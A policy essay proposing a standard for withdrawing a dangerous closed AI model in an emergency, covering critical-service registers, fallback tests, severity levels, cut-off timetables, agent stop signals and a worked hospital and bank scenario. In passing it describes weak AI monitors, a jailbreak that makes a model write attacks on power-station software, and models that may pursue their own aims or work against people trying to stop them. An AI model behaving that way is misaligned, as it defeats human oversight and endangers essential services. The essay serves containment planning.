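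Anthropic did much worse on its containment plan, scoring near the bottom. One criticism was that its August risk report doesn't mention limiting deployment as a response to a misaligned model. Scott explains that OpenAI did best on containment mostly because it had paused some of its work after the Hugging Face break-in and described the steps. Several companies said they had unpublished measures, so a low score doesn't prove that a developer has no plan, though hospitals can't use an unpublished plan to prepare for a shutdown.

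Developers have published more about when they would stop deploying a model than about how. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies' policies and finds commitments to stop deployment if dangerous abilities emerge before the right safeguards are ready. Customers can learn from these commitments why they might lose a model, but not how fast or in what order access would end.

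Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe caused by AI. They think the most likely one is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold "preparedness exercises", and Anthropic declined to comment. According to Curi, the planning focuses on educating members of Congress, so it may do little for customers.

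### Before an emergency

No government or company has adopted the standard proposed here, although some parts come from rules in force and others from published proposals. It applies only to closed models. Its main requirement is that every critical service be able to survive losing its model without warning. Extra time would let a service switch more safely, but no service should need it to avoid a disaster.

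The first part is a register of critical dependants, which are services whose sudden loss could kill or seriously injure people, or could stop payments, power or something equally essential. Each entry would give the model, the route by which it reaches the service, a contact available by phone at any hour, and the date of the last fallback test. DORA already makes European financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts. Extending them to hospitals and other users would be new, as would registering a single API key (the code that identifies a customer's program) instead of a whole organisation. A hospital would register the key it uses for urgent test results but not its press office's key.

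A regulator for each industry would approve the entries. The developer couldn't add names on its own, because officials lost confidence in Anthropic's list of Mythos users after the company seemed to have added names itself. Vendors would have to register on behalf of the customers who use a model through their products, since the developer often doesn't know who those customers are.

Each registered service would have an impact tolerance, which British banks already set for their important services. The customer would also measure how long the service takes to switch to its fallback. With both figures, the developer could tell which services need advance warning and how much.

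The fallback would have to come from another developer, and the customer would have to test it every six months. DORA requires banks to identify alternatives and test their exit plans, but requiring a second AI developer would be new. A manual process would also count if it could keep up with the work. Customers outside the United States would be safer with a manual process or an open-weight model, because the US government could order several American developers to cut them off at once.

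Contracts would include a transition period, as DORA requires for critical functions, and a new safety exception that would replace it with a shorter emergency timetable. O'Brien and colleagues proposed contract terms that let a developer restrict its model. The exception would go further and let a developer withdraw a model on its own suspicion without breaching its contracts. Cloud resellers and software vendors would put the same terms in their own contracts, so that nobody further down the chain was promised more than the developer could deliver.

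Finally, the developer, its resellers and the registered customers would hold a drill every year. The developer would reject requests from the registered keys for an hour at an agreed quiet time. Hosting and payment providers already have to test their incident plans every year, as Digital Matters points out. Government involvement also has a precedent. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that federal officials, AI companies and security firms held the first joint simulation of a cyberattack on a critical AI system in June 2024. Rehearsing a withdrawal, rather than an attack, would be new. A customer that failed the drill would come off the register until it passed, so that customers couldn't rely on extra time instead of preparing.

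### The first half hour

The emergency timetable would start when a developer or regulator received credible evidence of danger. Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has already been using an AI monitor to alert staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says the monitor would have alerted them more than a day before the break-in, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

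OpenAI's rule seems to cover only its own agents, and the standard would extend it to customers. If staff couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, the developer would put the whole model into a reduced-ability mode and then assess how serious the danger was. Anthropic promises to assess the danger before reducing the model's abilities.

Monitors would miss too much to be the only trigger for the timetable. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its monitor on 40 simulated attacks, it caught only eight of them in all ten trials, and half of them went undetected in every trial. Outsiders would therefore need somewhere to send evidence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has proposed a suitable process, in which the US government would collect reports of new jailbreaks in one place, assess their severity and respond accordingly (CNAS, 2026).

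### Severity levels and the order of cut-off

If restricting the model can contain the danger, the developer should do that and leave the model available. The three severity levels would apply when restricting it isn't enough.

At Level 1, the model gives substantial help with serious harm, but few people know how to get that help and nobody seems to be using it. At Level 2, attackers are using that help, or anyone easily could, and the result could kill people or disable an essential service. At Level 3, the harm may be hours away, and letting even trusted customers keep using the model could allow it to happen.

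| Who loses the model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous accounts and high-risk uses | 24 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Other identified customers | 3 days | 12 hours | 1 hour |
| Registered essential services, such as payments | 7 days | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Registered life-critical services | 14 days | 48 hours | 1 hour |

The times are maximums, counted from the first credible evidence. Registered customers would lose access to the model as soon as they confirmed that their fallbacks worked, so most would probably stop using it well before their deadlines.

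Two published proposals help define the levels. Anthropic's jailbreak scale could help separate Level 1 from Level 2 when the danger is hacking, but it doesn't link its scores to withdrawal. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses three severity classes for AI systems that escape control. It recommends automatic circuit breakers when a system escapes by accident, and gradually stronger measures when it works against the people trying to stop it.

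The thresholds and times are new. RAND found no clear thresholds shared by developers that this standard could adopt. The 48 hours at Level 2 is close to the 45 hours that the earlier calculation gave vetted organisations when the danger was high, but that calculation used invented figures. Regulators should expect to change the times after the first few drills.

O'Brien and colleagues proposed keeping a model available to an approved list during an incident. The order of cut-off extends that idea to four groups, and the details are new. Which uses count as high-risk would depend on the danger. After a hacking jailbreak, they would include security work and any agent that can run code, even one operated by a well-known company. After a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons, they would include laboratory work, and most coding agents could stay on longer. Security teams that the regulator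 had vetted in advance could stay on with the registered group at Levels 1 and 2 so they could keep repairing flaws.

A new model would have few registered customers or none, because customers would have to test a fallback and get the regulator's approval before registering. Fable 5's register would have been nearly empty on June 12. If a model that new turned out to be dangerous, the developer could cut off almost everyone within 12 hours at Level 2.

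### When to skip the stages

The developer would have to go straight to Level 3 if attackers had broken into registered customers' accounts, because the trusted group would then include the attackers. It would also have to do so if the model might be pursuing its own aims and nobody knew how far the problem went, or if an irreversible harm could happen within hours and reduced-ability mode couldn't prevent it.

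A senior employee named in advance by the developer could declare Level 3 alone, and so could an authorised official. Both would have to agree before anyone lowered the level, because the developer has a reason to play down the danger. This rule is new. An official's order would have to name a level, so that customers knew their deadlines, and it would lapse after seven days unless a judge renewed it.

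A one-hour limit would be much shorter than the delay in June, when users lost access to Fable 5 more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived. Developers could probably meet the limit on their own services. The cloud companies would have to show in drills that they could meet it too.

### Reduced abilities, safe stops and notices

In reduced-ability mode, a registered key would accept only the kind of request its owner had registered. The hospital could submit test results and have them ranked by urgency, but it couldn't use the model to browse the web or write code. Other customers could still have ordinary conversations with the model, but they couldn't use tools or ask about the dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues suggested most of these limits, and Fable 5's filters already apply one of them by sending certain requests to an older model. Limits based on the register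 would be new, and they would sometimes block harmless work, as Fable 5's new filter did.

Companies can already buy tools to limit their own agents. *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring* (Kovacs, 2026) describes controls that give an agent access for one task at a time and tighten it as the agent's risk rises. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a switch that can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the logins the agent needs. In November, CrowdStrike (2026) introduced a switch that lets companies quickly control access to AI models. These descriptions come from the vendors selling the products, and a yearly drill would show whether the switches work.

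Agents would also need a way to stop safely, which their owners would build into the software around the model. The developer would send a distinct stop signal so that the software didn't treat the withdrawal as an ordinary error and keep retrying. On receiving the signal, the software would finish its current action, start nothing else and alert a person. The developer would allow five minutes for this at Levels 1 and 2, and no time at Level 3.

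The signal would be new, but regulators could base the rest of the requirement on existing advice. The University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment* (2026) describes a playbook, published by Canada's AI safety institute, for keeping agents from causing harm beyond their tasks. Organisations can adapt the playbook to their own level of risk.

The developer would send all notices through one channel, as signed messages that both people and software could read, and would then phone registered services. Britain already requires critical third parties to communicate promptly with client firms during major incidents. The standard would add a single format for every customer and require resellers to pass notices on unchanged. Each notice would give the level, the customer's deadline and the uses still allowed, but would not describe the jailbreak.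 At Level 2 the developer would send notices only after cutting off the anonymous accounts, so that attackers got no warning.

### Who does what

| | Before | During | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Names who can order a cut-off; runs the drills | Grades the danger; cuts off each group on time; sends notices | Repairs the model; publishes its account |
| Cloud reseller | Proves that it can remove a model within an hour | Follows the same order and deadlines; passes on notices | Restores access when the developer does |
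| Customer | Sets its tolerance; tests its fallback; builds safe stops | Stops its agents; switches; confirms that it has left | Closes unfinished tasks; reports its losses |
| Regulator | Approves the register; checks the drills | Raises the level if the developer has set it too low | Approves the return; publishes its reasons |

Most of the reseller's duties are new. The standard would fail without them, because a slow reseller could leave a dangerous model running no matter how quickly the developer acted.

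Each country would need one authority to set the level for every industry. The EU's AI Office could probably do this. The United States has no obvious candidate, but CNAS has suggested that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency hold monthly meetings with developers about jailbreaks and defences. These meetings would give officials some knowledge and contacts to draw on in an emergency.

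Customers should also prepare for an order that doesn't follow the standard. The June order separated users by nationality, and Baker McKenzie advises American companies to work out which employees could keep using a model under such an order.

### Bringing the model back

The government had no published test for letting Fable 5 return. Constellation Research thought the biggest lesson of the affair was that there was no set process for approving leading models.

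Under the standard, outside testers would repeat the original attack, and their own variations of it, on the repaired model. The model could return when it gave attackers no more help than they could easily get elsewhere. Registered customers would also rerun their test cases, because a new filter might block their work. If the danger had come from the model's own aims, the developer would also have to explain what had caused the behaviour and show that the cause was gone. O'Brien and colleagues included an independent review before a model's return among their measures, but the specific criteria here are new.

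The developer would then restore access in reverse order. Registered services would come back first and anonymous accounts last, with at least a day between groups so that staff could watch for new problems. The return of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is a precedent, although cloud customers had to wait longer than Anthropic's direct customers. Under the standard, direct and cloud customers in the same group would regain access together. Agents would stay off until their owners had closed the tasks left open by the withdrawal.

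Within 30 days, the developer and the regulator would each publish an account of what happened. The accounts would cover when each group lost access, how many fallbacks failed, what the disruption cost and whether anyone misused the model during the notice period. The developer could withhold technical details until it had fixed the flaw. O'Brien and colleagues proposed that developers investigate the cause of an incident, but a deadline and a duty to publish would be new.

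### One emergency at two levels

Suppose a developer has been selling a model for a year. At 10:00 on a Tuesday, a researcher reports that a paragraph posted on a public forum makes the model write working attacks on the software that runs power stations.

A hospital uses the model to rank about 60 test results an hour by urgency and has a tolerance of 30 minutes' delay. The British bank from the earlier example uses it to check doubtful payments and has a tolerance of four hours. Both are on the register. A software company that isn't on the register has an agent copying an online shop's customer records into a new database.

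At first the danger looks like Level 2, because anyone can use the paragraph but nobody seems to have attacked a power station.

| Time | Hospital | Bank | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:30, reduced-ability mode | Carries on as normal | Carries on as normal | Gets the stop signal, finishes one batch of records and closes its database login |
| 11:00, anonymous accounts and high-risk uses off | Learns that it has until 10:00 on Thursday | Learns that it has until 10:00 on Wednesday and starts to switch | Loses the model |
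| 12:00 | Starts its backup model alongside the old one | Sets up its backup while the old model checks payments | Engineers check the finished batches |
| 14:00 | Compares the two models' rankings | Switches to its backup and gives up the old model | Another model takes over, using the log of completed batches |
| 9:00 on Wednesday | Switches to its backup and gives up the old model | Runs on its backup | Finishes the copying |

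No test result or payment has to be delayed. The hospital keeps using a dangerous model for 23 hours after the report, but anyone who stole the hospital's key that night could use it only to rank test results.

Now suppose two power companies report break-ins at 10:15, and investigators trace the attacks to a stolen key on the register. The attackers have somehow got around the limits on its use. The developer declares Level 3 at 10:20, and by 10:30 the developer and the cloud companies have cut off everyone.

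| Time | Hospital | Bank | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:30, model off for everyone | Fixed rules flag the most extreme results; two doctors leave a routine clinic to read the rest | Doubtful payments start to queue; the bank calls in 40 staff | Stops partway through a batch |
| 10:40 | The doctors are on their way | 167 payments are waiting | Its software deletes the half-copied batch and closes the login; the originals are safe |
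| 10:45 | The doctors start reading, and each result waits about 15 minutes | 250 payments are waiting | Engineers check the finished batches |
| 11:30 | Backup model takes over | Staff start checking 400 payments an hour, while 1,000 more arrive | Another model takes over from the log |
| 13:30 | Runs on its backup | Backup model takes over, with 2,200 payments waiting, the oldest for 2 hours and 12 minutes | Continues copying |

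Both registered services stay within their tolerances, but the hospital has to postpone a clinic and the bank has a difficult afternoon. The bank would have exceeded its tolerance if it hadn't fixed its switching procedure after its first test.

The hospital has no spare capacity for reading results. Two doctors can each read 30 an hour, just enough to keep up with the 60 that arrive. If one doctor were away, the backlog would grow by 30 results every hour. By 11:15 the next result in the queue would have waited 30 minutes, the limit, and by 11:30 the wait would be about 38 minutes. The hospital should find this out in a drill and train a third doctor.

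### Abuse of the register

Companies will want to be on the register because they would keep the model longer than unregistered competitors. To keep that advantage small, the standard would limit each registration to one key and one kind of request, end the customer's access as soon as its fallback worked, and require the customer to pass a drill every year. Regulators could also publish the number of entries in each industry, so that outsiders would notice if hundreds of advertising firms were registered as essential services.

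A list can also leave out people who belong on it. Scott reports that in August several security researchers, all outside the United States and Europe, suddenly lost their place in an OpenAI programme that gives vetted users less restricted models. OpenAI called it a technical error and told them to verify themselves again. A hospital dropped in the same way at Level 2 would lose the model 47 hours early, so drills should also check that registered keys keep working when the developer cuts off other customers.

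Attackers would have good reason to steal the register, because it would show them which hospitals depend on which model and which keys would work longest in an emergency. Splitting it up would be safer. The developer would hold the keys and the group each belongs to, the regulator would hold the details of the service, and only the customer would have its full fallback plan. Customers could also replace their keys every month, so a stolen copy would soon be out of date.

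Some risk would remain because a developer knows a good deal about its customers from their bills. Financial regulators accept a similar risk when they collect DORA registers. If someone stole enough of the register to endanger the trusted group, the developer would have to treat the next emergency as Level 3, and the registered services would need their zero-notice plans.

### The cost of drills and second suppliers

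Suppose a yearly drill costs a bank $50,000 in staff time, and there is a 5% chance each year of a sudden withdrawal. The drill pays for itself if it reduces the loss from a withdrawal by at least $1 million. A large bank could easily save that much by finding out in advance that only one engineer can change a setting. A small accounting firm couldn't, but it wouldn't have to hold drills under the standard because it would not be on the register.

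Drills on live services carry some risk. The hospital should hold its drill when few patients are waiting and have doctors ready to read every result. The developer should be able to restore the model within a minute if something goes wrong.

The hardest objection concerns small customers that provide vital services, such as a rural clinic with no technical staff. The clinic probably gets the model through a software vendor, which could keep one fallback for all its customers. If reserving enough capacity on a second model for 200 clinics cost $1 million a year, each would pay $5,000. GitHub Copilot already offers models from several developers in one product, so vendors know how to build this. The regulator could add up the entries that name each fallback and check that its supplier has enough capacity for them all.

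Some clinics couldn't afford even that. They could rely on a manual process if they had enough staff, but the clinics with the least money are often short of staff too. Under the standard, a clinic with neither kind of fallback couldn't register, and it shouldn't use the model for urgent care. Its patients would then go without a tool that patients at a large hospital have, and they might be worse off every day to guard against an emergency that may never happen. A health ministry that found this unacceptable could pay the clinic's $5,000.
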